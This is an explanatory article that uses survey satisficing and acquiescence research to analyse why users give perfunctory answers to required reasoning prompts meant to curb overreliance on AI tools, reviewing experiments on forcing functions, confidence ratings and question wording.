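# Survey satisficing as a model of perfunctory answers to required reasoning prompts in AI tools

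## Required reasoning prompts and how people answer questions

A required reasoning prompt is a step in a software tool that makes the user give a reason or rate their confidence before continuing. Designers add these prompts to AI tools because users often accept incorrect AI output, which researchers call overreliance.

A hypothetical student drafts a short research proposal and gets eight suggestions for improving it from an AI. The student must accept or reject each one and type a brief reason. The student accepts all eight and types "it's reasonable" each time. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) found this phrase among the reasons university students wrote when a class exercise required them to justify every decision.

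Nobody can tell from those eight entries whether the student thought about the suggestions. The student may have weighed each one and not bothered to write the thinking down, or may have read none of them. The second case would be perfunctory compliance, which means meeting the requirement in form with little or no thought behind the answer. Lawmakers have started to worry about this too. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on AI in medicine that a Utah state office posted in November 2026. The draft defines what counts as meaningful review by a clinician. Confirming only that a form is complete would not count, and neither would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time to judge them.

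Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. People who are tired of a questionnaire, or never cared about it, often give the first acceptable answer. Researchers have developed a theory of when this happens and run many experiments on it. If people treat required reasoning prompts the same way, designers could use the theory and much of the practical advice that comes with it.

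### Forms of the prompt

The simplest required reasoning prompt is an empty text box. Tao and colleagues hoped theirs would slow users down at the moment of accepting an AI output and prompt self-explanation, a teaching technique in which learners put their reasoning into words and notice the gaps as they do so. They also mention press reports of instructors in Australia who make students keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output. A minimum length rules out answers as short as "it's reasonable", but not longer answers that are just as perfunctory.

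Some designers replace the open "why?" with a more pointed question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) worked with an AI writing assistant that plans its work and then produces a draft. Before reviewing the draft, users had to answer short questions about the plan. In one version the questions were about the plan's hidden assumptions, and in another they were about what would change if a key step were different. In an experiment with 214 people, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but users found the what-if questions more helpful, so users' own sense of which prompt made them think is a poor guide to which one worked.

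Picking a reason from a menu takes less effort than typing one into a text box. Clinical alerts, an older kind of software, use such menus. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it picked a reason from a list, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". The plans for *MultiRetNet*, an AI system that grades diabetic eye disease from scans, include a similar step, in which a clinician who rejects the AI's grade records a code such as low image quality or anatomical implausibility.

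Reasoning prompts are meant partly to influence the user and partly to create a useful record. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a design proposal for hospital software, recommends letting clinicians give a short reason for disagreeing, without requiring free text, because disagreement can reveal that the model lacked some context or used an unsuitable threshold. But in these systems clinicians are expected to give a reason only when they disagree with the software. This makes agreeing easier, which is an odd incentive if the concern is overreliance.

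Another form is a confidence scale, on which users rate how sure they are, often from 1 to 5. Rating their confidence is meant to lead users to rely on the AI when they are unsure and on their own judgment when they are sure. This helps only if their confidence matches how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues in which better-calibrated self-confidence led to more rational reliance on AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) makes a more limited claim, that exercises to calibrate self-confidence can help with discrete decisions but are not enough by themselves.

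People seem to act on the confidence they report. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a problem, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when they had rated their confidence 1, and in 35.9% when they had rated it 5. This correlation doesn't show whether rating their confidence changed what participants did. A rating is also easy to give without thought, since one click near the middle of the scale will always be accepted.

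The most demanding kind of prompt makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers class it as a cognitive forcing function, an interface step meant to make users think before accepting AI advice. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives two reasons to ask for the user's answer first. People who see a recommendation first tend to anchor on it, and people who have already committed to an answer should be curious about why the AI disagrees.

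Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw it with an explanation but no forcing function identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing function and 49% for those with no AI. The 27% combines three designs: answering before seeing the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, and clicking a button to request it. The study found no significant difference among the three, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to having participants answer first.

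Forcing functions do not help in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

### The four steps of an answer

Ghosh and colleagues point out that designers usually describe these prompts by their mechanics (a box, a delay, a rating) rather than by the thinking they are meant to produce. That makes it hard to say why one prompt works better than another. Survey research has terms for describing that thinking.

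On the usual account, answering a question takes four steps. The respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgment from it, and turns that judgment into one of the available responses. Some versions add a last step in which the respondent edits the answer, for instance to look better. The table shows the four steps for a survey question and an AI prompt. The survey question is "How satisfied are you with the bus service in your area?", with four options from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". In the AI prompt, the student from the opening example must accept or reject a suggestion and give a reason. The suggestion is to move the proposal's hypothesis to the end, after a long background section.

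| Step | Survey question | AI prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Work out which buses count, and over what period | Work out what the change would do to the draft, and what would count as a reason |
| Searching memory | Recall late buses, missed connections, easy trips | Recall what the assignment requires and how such proposals usually open; reread the draft |
| Judgment | Weigh the good trips against the bad ones | Decide whether this proposal would be better with its hypothesis at the end |
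| Response | Pick the option that comes closest | Click accept or reject, and put the judgment into words |

People can skip the two middle steps and still give an answer that doesn't look odd on its own. For example, a survey respondent can tick "fairly satisfied", and a student can click accept and type "it's reasonable".

The four steps are mainly a way to locate where errors arise. Researchers have little direct evidence that people go through all four or follow this order.

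The survey model also fits AI prompts imperfectly. Survey respondents work mostly from memory, whereas the student has the draft and the suggestion on screen, so much of the student's search for information is reading. More importantly, the student gives both a decision and a reason for it, and may have settled the decision before reaching the text box. The student then only has to explain why they clicked accept, which they can do without looking at the suggestion again. AI suggestions also tend to come with an argument for accepting them, and a user who lacks a reason can repeat that argument, as some of Tao and colleagues' students did.

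### Satisficing, and how researchers infer it

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He argued that people often cannot find the best option, or lack the resources to search for it, so they set a threshold for what is acceptable and take the first option that meets it.

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick later applied the idea to questionnaires. Satisficing means giving a good enough answer with less effort than the best answer would take, while its opposite, optimizing, means thoroughly carrying out every mental step of answering. Satisficing is weak when respondents go through all the steps less thoroughly, and strong when they skip memory search and judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable.

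Satisficing adds motivation to the four steps of answering a question. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) points out that the cognitive model of answering had mainly covered how people understand and remember, and had neglected whether they want to make the effort. Motivation seems to matter with AI advice as well. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, on average, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the psychiatric study that *AI Watchdog* cites, the forcing steps failed particularly among people low in this trait.

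Much of the evidence on survey satisficing comes from split-ballot experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold much the same views, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the question. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, dates experiments that compare ways of asking the same question back about a century.

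Suppose 2,000 people answer the bus question in such an experiment. Half of them see "very satisfied" at the top of the list, and 30% of that group choose it. The other half see it at the bottom, and 22% choose it. Chance would seldom produce an eight-point gap between groups this large, so the answers of at least 8% of respondents must have depended on the order of the options. The researcher still cannot identify these respondents, because someone who thought hard and chose "very satisfied" gives the same answer as someone who stopped reading at the first option.

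Survey researchers usually infer low effort because the data don't record how much thought went into an answer, and attitude questions have no correct answers to check responses against. They look for patterns that careful answering should not produce, such as agreeing with both a statement and its opposite, or giving the same rating to twenty items in a row.

An answer pattern that fits satisficing may have other explanations. A respondent may rate twenty items alike because they seem alike, or may read the order of the options as a hint about which answer is normal. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of satisficing than it seems until someone varies a supposed cause, such as fatigue, and sees the pattern change.

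Researchers who study AI prompts have an advantage here because they can plant bad advice. Tao and colleagues gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed, and Buçinca and colleagues decided in advance which meals their simulated AI would get wrong. The experimenters therefore knew which advice a user should reject, and could score the decision separately from anything the user wrote about it.

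### A careful answer and a better decision

A required reasoning prompt can be judged by whether it produces careful answers, meaning ones the user worked out for the case at hand, and by whether it improves decisions. Decisions improve if the prompt leads users to reject more bad advice without an equal increase in the good advice they reject, or to accept more good advice without an equal increase in the bad advice they accept. Satisficing theory is about the answers. A survey is run to collect answers, which have no further consequences for the respondent, whereas an AI tool asks for reasons in order to improve a decision. The theory could therefore be right about how thin the typed reasons will be and still mislead a designer about whether to require them.

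A fall in overreliance does not necessarily mean that people make better decisions overall. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing functions helped participants when the AI was wrong. But across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% with simple explanations.

The quality of people's answers to a prompt doesn't always match the quality of their decisions. Tao and colleagues' students often wrote shallow reasons, yet those who had to write them accepted fewer flawed suggestions than classmates who only clicked. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse among 48 doctors and final-year medical students. They listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal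 or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three blocks. Half of the participants had to give their own classification and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer.

Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, which suggests that they kept listening properly to the end. Their final answers did get worse. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's verdict first. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had 24 people and the experimenters had also mismatched sound and picture in that block. But the participants had done the thinking the prompt was meant to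 produce, and then they dropped correct answers in favour of wrong advice.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when participants disagreed with the AI, they doubted their own first answers sooner than they doubted the AI, perhaps because the instructions had put the system's accuracy at 96%.

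## Weak and strong satisficing and their three causes

Krosnick developed satisficing theory in the late 1980s with the sociologist Duane Alwin. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) begins with the observation that answering a survey takes a lot of effort and brings little reward. An interviewer may ask someone how often they saw a doctor last year, then for thoughtful opinions on one political controversy after another. Some respondents will make the effort because they enjoy expressing themselves, like a mental challenge or want to help the government make better policy. Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many people satisfy these desires early in the interview and then grow tired and impatient.

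Other respondents never had such motives. In *Survey Research*, a review of the field, Krosnick (1999) notes that some people agree to take part more or less automatically, or because a course requires it. They have agreed to answer, but not necessarily to answer well. (Tao and colleagues' students were in a similar position, since a class exercise required them to give reasons.) Respondents who have lost interest still face more questions, and they can answer them with less work by lowering their standard for an acceptable answer.

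### What happens at each step

Answering even one question well takes a lot of work. Krosnick divides understanding the question into four steps: taking in the words, grouping them into concepts, working out how the concepts relate, and keeping that interpretation while discarding the original wording. The respondent then has to search memory, form a judgment and choose a response.

The table shows what people do at each step in weak and in strong satisficing.

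| Step | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Thinks less about what the question means | Interprets the question superficially |
| Searching memory | Searches less widely | Skips this step |
| Judgment | Combines the results carelessly | Skips this step |
| Response | Chooses an option imprecisely | Chooses an option that should look reasonable to the researcher |

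When answering the question about satisfaction with local buses, a weak satisficer might remember one late bus, think no further and choose a low rating. A strong satisficer doesn't think about buses at all, and might choose "fairly satisfied" because nobody is likely to question it.

Krosnick suggests that strong satisficers look for a cue in the question's wording that points to an answer they can easily choose and, if necessary, defend. If they find no cue, they may choose arbitrarily. Their standard for a "good enough" answer is therefore one that another person would accept, rather than the rough report of their own opinion that weak satisficers settle for. A student who types "it's reasonable" without reading the AI's suggestion is applying the strong satisficer's standard.

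Descriptions of strong satisficing vary slightly. The systematic review *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts et al., 2019) describes it as skipping one or more stages of answering. Krosnick describes it as skipping both the memory search and the judgment stage. Someone who recalls several bus trips but never weighs them up would be a strong satisficer under the review's description but not under Krosnick's.

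Krosnick's (1991) *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* lists six behaviours that satisficing can produce. Roberts and colleagues assign two of them to weak satisficing: choosing the first acceptable option, which produces response-order effects, and acquiescence, which is agreeing with a statement regardless of its content.

Krosnick attributes response-order effects to people's habit of looking for reasons in favour of whatever option they are considering. Survey writers seldom include absurd options, so respondents can find a reason to choose almost any of them. People reading a list usually start at the top, and their thoughts about the early options interfere with their thinking about the later ones. A weak satisficer may consider the later options only briefly, or stop at the first one that seems acceptable. Either way, the early options are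 more likely to be chosen, which is called a primacy effect. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before. The interviewer pauses for an answer after the last option, so that option gets the most thought and recency effects should be more common.

The other four behaviours belong to strong satisficing:

- endorsing the status quo, for example by choosing "keep things the same" in a question about changing a policy
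- straightlining, or giving every item in a set the same rating
- saying "don't know" instead of working out an opinion
- "mental coin-flipping", or choosing an option at random.

Some responses don't fit this classification neatly. In the 1999 review, Krosnick describes respondents who accept a statement regardless of its content to avoid evaluating it. They seem to skip judgment altogether, which would make this strong satisficing. And "don't know" may not be satisficing at all, because it is the best possible answer from someone who has searched their memory and found nothing.

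Krosnick places weak and strong satisficing on a single continuum that runs from optimizing to strong satisficing. Weak satisficing covers the range between them, from slightly hurried answers to ones given with barely any thought.

A person can also move along the continuum while answering. The student with eight AI suggestions might reread the draft carefully for the first two, skim it for the next three, and type "it's reasonable" for the last three without looking at it. Calling this student a "satisficer" would hide when the effort declined, which is the most useful information.

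### The three causes

Krosnick proposes that people are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder, when they have less ability to do it, and when they are less motivated to do it well.

Task difficulty includes how hard it is to understand the question and its options, and to retrieve and work with the relevant information. It also depends on the setting. A question is harder when the interviewer reads too fast or there is a distraction in the room.

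Krosnick's concept of ability is broader than intelligence. People have more ability if they are good at complex mental operations, have practice in thinking about the topic, or have already formed a judgment on it. A daily bus passenger who complains about the service every week has high ability for the bus question, whatever their schooling. Researchers mostly measure ability more narrowly. Of the 141 articles that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 36 used respondents' highest level of education to indicate ability, and only four or five looked at knowledge of the topic or practice in thinking about it.

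Motivation has the most varied sources. Krosnick lists the respondent's need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking), how important the topic is to them, their belief that the questionnaire will have useful consequences, the interviewer's behaviour, and fatigue. Roberts and colleagues also found studies that used accountability, or whether respondents expect to have to justify their answers.

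Respondents can be expected to satisfice more late in a questionnaire because they get tired. Krosnick counts fatigue as a loss of motivation, but it presumably also reduces ability by making it harder to remember and reason. An experiment that only compares early and late questions can't separate the two effects. The cause affects which remedy would work, because a reminder that the answers are important might restore motivation but wouldn't make a tired person think more clearly.

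The belief that answers matter may be especially relevant to required reasoning prompts. Someone who types reasons into a box and never hears about them again has little cause to think anyone reads them. By Krosnick's account, this should make satisficing more likely even if the decision itself is important to the user, because the answer doesn't seem to have consequences.

The early evidence that interest in the topic motivates respondents is poor. Krosnick and Alwin used a national survey from 1980 in which some respondents rated how important it was for a child to have each of thirteen qualities, such as honesty and good manners. They expected parents to care more about the question than people without children, and so to distinguish more between the qualities. But the correlation between being a parent and the spread of a respondent's ratings was -0.07, which was not statistically significant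 and was in the opposite direction to the one they expected. Being a parent is a crude measure of interest, since plenty of people without children have views on how to raise them. Krosnick's later review still lists personal importance as one of the causes, although it also cites a study in which people who found the topic less important were no more susceptible to response-order effects.

*Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* (Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu, 2017) supports all three causes. When a survey asked about amounts of money, rounding was more common among people with low ability, among people with low motivation, and on harder questions. Respondents who consulted their financial records, which makes the task easier, rounded less, so the researchers could connect rounding to a specific difficulty, finding the right figure. However, rounding is not one of Krosnick's six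 behaviours, and a person who is unsure of an amount has good reason to give a round number.

The three causes are also harder to separate than the theory implies. A question about last year's bus trips is difficult for someone who rarely takes the bus, which could be described as either high difficulty or low ability. Difficulty may also reduce motivation. *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions* describes the effect of difficult tasks on respondents' motivation to give complete and accurate information as a neglected part of survey measurement. If hard questions discourage people, making a question harder increases satisficing both directly and by lowering motivation.

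### The formula

Krosnick combined the three causes in a formula. As Roberts and colleagues give it:

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The letter p stands for probability, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. The result rises with difficulty, which is in the numerator, and falls with ability and motivation, which are in the denominator.

Suppose all three weights are 1, and a respondent with an ability of 4 and a motivation of 4 gets a question with a difficulty of 2. (The numbers and their scales are invented.) The formula gives 2 / (4 × 4) = 0.125. If the respondent then gets bored and motivation falls to 2, the result doubles to 2 / (4 × 2) = 0.25.

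Halving motivation always doubles the result, but the size of the increase depends on the other two causes:

| Difficulty | Ability | Result with motivation 4 | Result with motivation 2 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Boredom adds 0.125 for the able respondent with the easier question, and four times as much for the less able respondent with the harder one. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. If the causes were additive, the same loss of motivation would add the same amount of satisficing in every row. Krosnick allowed that the effects might be additive but thought "their relations are more likely to be multiplicative".

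Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A bored person may still answer an easy question carefully, and a motivated person may manage a hard one. Making a question easier should also help people with low ability or motivation most. For example, with an ability of 4, cutting difficulty from 4 to 2 lowers the result by 0.125 if motivation is 4, but by 0.25 if motivation is 2.

The formula does not give a true probability, even though its result is labelled p, because the result can exceed 1. For example, a difficulty of 4, an ability of 1 and a motivation of 1 give a result of 4. The formula also divides by zero when motivation is zero.

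The result also depends on how the researcher numbers the scales. If one respondent has an ability of 1 and a motivation of 4, and another has 2 for both, their products are equal, so the formula gives them the same tendency to satisfice. If the researcher starts both scales one point higher, the products become 10 and 9, and the second respondent now appears more likely to satisfice, even though neither person has changed.

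The weights can't make motivation count for more than ability. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, the three weights reduce to a single number, a₁ / (a₂ × a₃), that multiplies every result. Doubling ability therefore has the same effect as doubling motivation, whatever the weights are. Making one count for more would require exponents, for example squaring motivation.

One way to repair the formula is to treat its result as odds, which keeps the probability below 100%. Odds of 0.125 correspond to a probability of about 11%, and odds of 0.25 to 20%. But this also changes the predicted interaction. In the three rows of the table, halving motivation would raise the probability of satisficing by about 9, 13 and 17 percentage points. The effect still grows from row to row but no longer doubles, and a study would need more respondents to detect the difference.

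Whether a researcher finds an interaction can therefore depend on how they measure satisficing and which statistical model they use. Roberts and colleagues see the shortage of observed interactions as a possible challenge to the theory, since only half of the studies that could have tested for them reported any. The concern is reasonable, but the formula is too imprecise to show how large an interaction the studies should have found, and it works better as a summary of whether each cause increases or decreases satisficing.

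### A choice or an automatic shortcut

The theory leaves unclear whether people decide to satisfice. Krosnick often writes as if they do. He says respondents face a dilemma, shift their strategy and "compromise their standards", which suggests that they weigh the effort of a better answer against its benefit and decide it isn't worth it.

Roberts and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with research on judgment, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised with the terms "system 1" and "system 2". System 1 thinking is fast and largely automatic, while system 2 thinking is slow and effortful. The two interact to produce shortcuts, which people often don't notice they are using. On this view, a respondent could satisfice while sincerely believing they had answered carefully. The review found that very few articles discuss how far satisficing is under conscious control.

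Researchers' definitions of satisficing differ in how far they treat it as a choice. Kraemer, who studies people who answer the same survey repeatedly, describes it as shortcuts that respondents take to reduce their effort, which implies a choice. *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*, an article by the polling company YouGov, describes it as what happens when people run low on cognitive resources but continue because they feel an obligation to the researcher. That sounds more like exhaustion than a decision. The article's experiment only slightly supports this view, because three questions with emotionally charged political content raised satisficing by roughly 1 percentage point.

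Weak and strong satisficing may differ in how much awareness they involve. Krosnick's strong satisficers choose an answer because they could defend it if challenged, which seems hard to do without some awareness. But the account of response-order effects relies on people's tendency to look for reasons in favour of an option, which presumably nobody chooses to have. A weak satisficer might choose to hurry without realising that hurrying favours the options at the top of the list.

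If users choose to give thin answers to required reasoning prompts, a designer could try to change what they gain or lose by doing so, for instance by having a colleague read the reasons. If the shortcut is automatic, users may not know they have anything to correct, and an interruption such as a cognitive forcing function makes more sense. Repetition could also turn a choice into a habit, so that someone who decides to type "it's reasonable" at the third prompt might be typing it without thinking by the thirtieth.

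Researchers could learn more by asking people, right after they answer, how hard they tried. Respondents who satisfice by choice should often know that they made little effort, although they may not admit it. Those who satisfice automatically should report more effort than their answers show. Only three of the 141 articles reviewed by Roberts and colleagues measured motivation by self-reported effort.

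## Wording experiments on agreeing by default

Satisficing can lead people to agree with a statement whatever it says. This behaviour, called acquiescence, is the form of satisficing most like accepting an AI's suggestion unread. The student with eight suggestions is in effect responding to eight claims, such as "this proposal would be better with its hypothesis at the end". Clicking accept is like ticking "agree" beside "the buses in my area are usually on time". Survey researchers compare answers to different wordings to separate belief from agreeing by default.

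### Opposite statements and forced choices

The basic method is to give one random group a statement and another group its reverse. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) gives an example about crime. One group reads that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and the other reads that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Anyone who agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second. If 60% of one group agree with the first but only 50% of the other disagree with the second, the gap suggests that some people would have agreed with either.

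Researchers can also compare a statement with a forced choice that contains no claim to agree with, such as "Which is more to blame for crime, individuals or social conditions?" Or they can give the same people two opposing statements and count those who contradict themselves.

Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, pooled studies of all three kinds:

| Comparison | Average result | Difference |
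| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite statements, different people | 52% agreed with a statement, 42% disagreed with its opposite | 10 points |
| Statement and forced choice | More people agreed with a view than chose it in a forced choice | 14 points |
| Opposite statements, same people | 22% agreed with both, 10% disagreed with both | 12 points |

They put the overall effect at about ten percentage points.

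The two comparisons of opposite statements estimate the same quantity: the people who agree with both statements minus those who disagree with both. The people who agree with a statement are those who consistently disagree with its opposite, plus those who agree with both. The people who disagree with the opposite are that same consistent group, plus those who disagree with both. Subtracting the second total from the first removes the consistent group and leaves the difference between the other two. The two estimates, 10 and 12, are close.

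Subtracting the 10% who disagreed with both statements makes sense because people contradict themselves for reasons other than a tendency to agree. They may misread a statement, or reject both because they think individuals and social conditions are equally to blame. If these reasons lead people to agree with both about as often as to disagree with both, they account for 10 of the 22 points.

The 14-point difference is harder to interpret. If people who agree by default split evenly in a forced choice, half of them will still pick the view in question, and the difference should be only 5 or 6 points. A forced choice probably also reminds people of an alternative that the single statement leaves out, so some of the 14 points may not come from acquiescence.

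If acquiescence distorts both versions of the agree/disagree question equally, the true share would be 47%, midway between 52% and 42%. Each version would then be wrong by five points, half the ten-point effect.

Writing a fair opposite of a statement is difficult, because simply inserting "not" leads people to make more mistakes. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number". They were wrong 35% of the time when the statement contained "not" and 2% of the time when it didn't. In another study, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer a positively worded question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with two.

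These mistakes can bias the estimate in either direction. Someone who knows that the Pope did not endorse Donald Trump might read "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump", miss the "not" and answer "false". The researcher would then count this person as believing that the endorsement happened, which raises apparent belief in the endorsement for the negative version and shrinks the gap between the versions. If most people believe the claim, the same mistake widens the gap.

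### Who agrees by default, and when

According to Krosnick and Presser, acquiescence is more common among people with less education, on difficult questions, and among respondents tired by many earlier questions. They also report that it is more common in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones. The first three findings match the theory's three causes of satisficing: low ability, a hard task and low motivation. The telephone could affect both difficulty and motivation, since the respondent can't see a list of options and the interviewer can't see the respondent losing interest.

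*Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* also cites studies in which people with lower cognitive ability gave more acquiescent answers to personality questionnaires. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender across Europe, cites evidence that acquiescence is higher among older and less educated people, and higher in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Satisficing doesn't obviously explain the national differences, because there is little reason to think Italians find the questions harder than Germans do. Different norms about contradicting people seem a more likely cause.

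Differences between groups in how readily they agree can mislead researchers more than the average effect does. Suppose a scale measures authoritarian attitudes only by asking people to agree with authoritarian statements. If less educated people agree more with everything, they will score as more authoritarian even if their views are the same as everyone else's. Political scientists warned about this in 1960, but it remains a problem. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests on scales of the kind used to measure populism, conspiracism, racism and sexism. In these tests, acquiescence could badly distort the relationship between two attitudes, and sometimes reversed its apparent direction.

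### Satisficing and its rivals

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations of acquiescence and say that each has some support. The first is politeness, since some people are agreeable and want to avoid friction. The second is deference. Respondents may assume that the researcher believes the statement, and those who see themselves as lower in status may go along with the apparent expert. The third is satisficing. People tend to look for reasons in favour of a statement, a habit Krosnick also uses to explain response-order effects, so someone who stops looking early will usually answer "agree".

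In a related account, people automatically accept a claim as they understand it. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes two phases in which the respondent first accepts the statement and then reconsiders it. Reconsidering takes effort, so people with little ability or motivation may skip it. On this account, rejecting a statement always takes more work than accepting it, so a user hurrying through AI suggestions would accept bad ones more often than they would reject good ones.

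Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Less educated people might acquiesce because the questions are harder for them or because they defer to a researcher with more education. Fatigue and difficulty better distinguish the explanations. A person's manners and social status don't change between question 5 and question 80, so if agreement rises between them, satisficing explains it better. Politeness also doesn't explain the telephone finding well, since contradicting someone should be more awkward in person. Acquiescence still appears in online surveys, where there is no interviewer to please.

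A fourth possibility is that agreeing is a stable personal tendency. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* cites links between acquiescence and agreeableness, low self-confidence and a lack of assertiveness. Krosnick and Presser report that people's tendencies to acquiesce on two occasions correlate at about 0.75 after one month, 0.67 after four months and 0.35 after four years. Squaring these correlations shows that the earlier tendency accounts for about 56% of the variance in the later one after one month and 12% after four years.

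So the tendency to agree lasts for months but is not fixed for life. This is consistent with satisficing, because ability and enjoyment of thinking are also fairly stable and would lead the same people to take shortcuts each time. Personality and satisficing may also work together. *Clusters of cultures* mentions the idea that acquiescence arises when an agreeable person answers a taxing questionnaire.

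Satisficing therefore explains better than rival theories when people acquiesce, although tests of the theory that use acquiescence have had mixed results. The rival theories are more plausible explanations of who acquiesces, especially across countries.

Deferring to a survey researcher only spoils the answer, because the researcher doesn't know a respondent's opinions better than the respondent does. An AI tool, however, may well give a better answer than its user would. Someone who accepts every suggestion unread from a system that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time, which could be better than they would do alone. This is one reason rising approval of AI-written code is hard to interpret. Programmers may be getting lazier, or they may have learned that the code is usually good.

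### Conspiracy beliefs and careless respondents

Estimates of acquiescence also depend on where the respondents come from. In December 2020, two political scientists showed claims about the 2016 US election to 2,055 people from Lucid, an online platform that supplies survey respondents. Some of the claims were true and some were fake news, and respondents could answer true, false or not sure. For each claim, respondents were randomly shown either the original wording, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or a version with "DID NOT" inserted. Belief in the claims was about 15 points higher with the original wording, so a survey that used only that wording would exaggerate how many people believe such claims.

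The study also reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as earlier research had found. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) re-examined the data in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* and found an error. Education had eight levels, but the platform had coded 14 people who chose "none of the above" as -3105. The analysis treated this code as a real education level, thousands of steps below the others, and those 14 people were enough to determine the slope of the fitted line.

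Without them, the result reversed, and the most educated people acquiesced most. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, the correction to the original article, Hill and Roberts (2025) accepted this and called it surprising, but the main finding about wording did not change.

Cruz and colleagues considered three explanations for the reversal:

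- Careless or dishonest respondents were falsely claiming postgraduate degrees.
- Highly educated people half-remembered the events and deferred to the researchers on the details.
- Highly educated people were less willing to answer "not sure" (32% of postgraduates' answers, against about 45% among people with a high school education or less), and so guessed more.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment on the original platform, now owned by Cint, and on Bovitz, a panel with a better record for response quality. Bovitz keeps a profile of each member, so the researchers could check respondents' reported education. They added eight claims about the 2024 election, a short test of political knowledge and an attention check, and removed the "not sure" option for some respondents at random.

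| | Original (Lucid) | Repeat (Lucid/Cint) | Repeat (Bovitz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents in main analysis | 1,400 | 2,193 | 3,036 |
| Gap between wordings | 14.7 points | 11.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Change in gap per step up in education | +2.2 points | +1.2 points | -0.3 points (not significant) |

The original platform reproduced the strange result. On Bovitz it disappeared, and the average gap was less than half as large.

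A few bad respondents could do this, because false answers distort small groups the most. Suppose a survey has 1,000 honest respondents, none of whom agrees by default, and 100 of them have postgraduate degrees. Then 50 more people join who falsely claim a postgraduate degree and answer "true" to everything. They would make up a third of the apparent postgraduates, so that group would show a gap of 33 points between the wordings. If the same 50 people had claimed less education, they would have joined 900 honest respondents and produced a gap of about 5 points.

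The results gave little support to the other two explanations. One new question concerned a rumour that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. The rumour was recent and famous enough that educated people had less need to defer to the researchers. On Lucid/Cint, the wording still changed agreement by nearly 25 points among self-described postgraduates, and only among them. On Bovitz, it made no significant difference at any level of education. Political knowledge was unrelated to acquiescence. The gap on Bovitz was largest when "not sure" was available, but offering that option didn't make educated people acquiesce more.

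Attention checks helped only partly. A respondent can read carefully enough to pass them and still lie about having a degree. On Lucid/Cint, 41% of respondents passed every check, compared with 66% on Bovitz. Among the Lucid/Cint respondents who passed every check, the gap still grew by 0.8 points with each step up in education.

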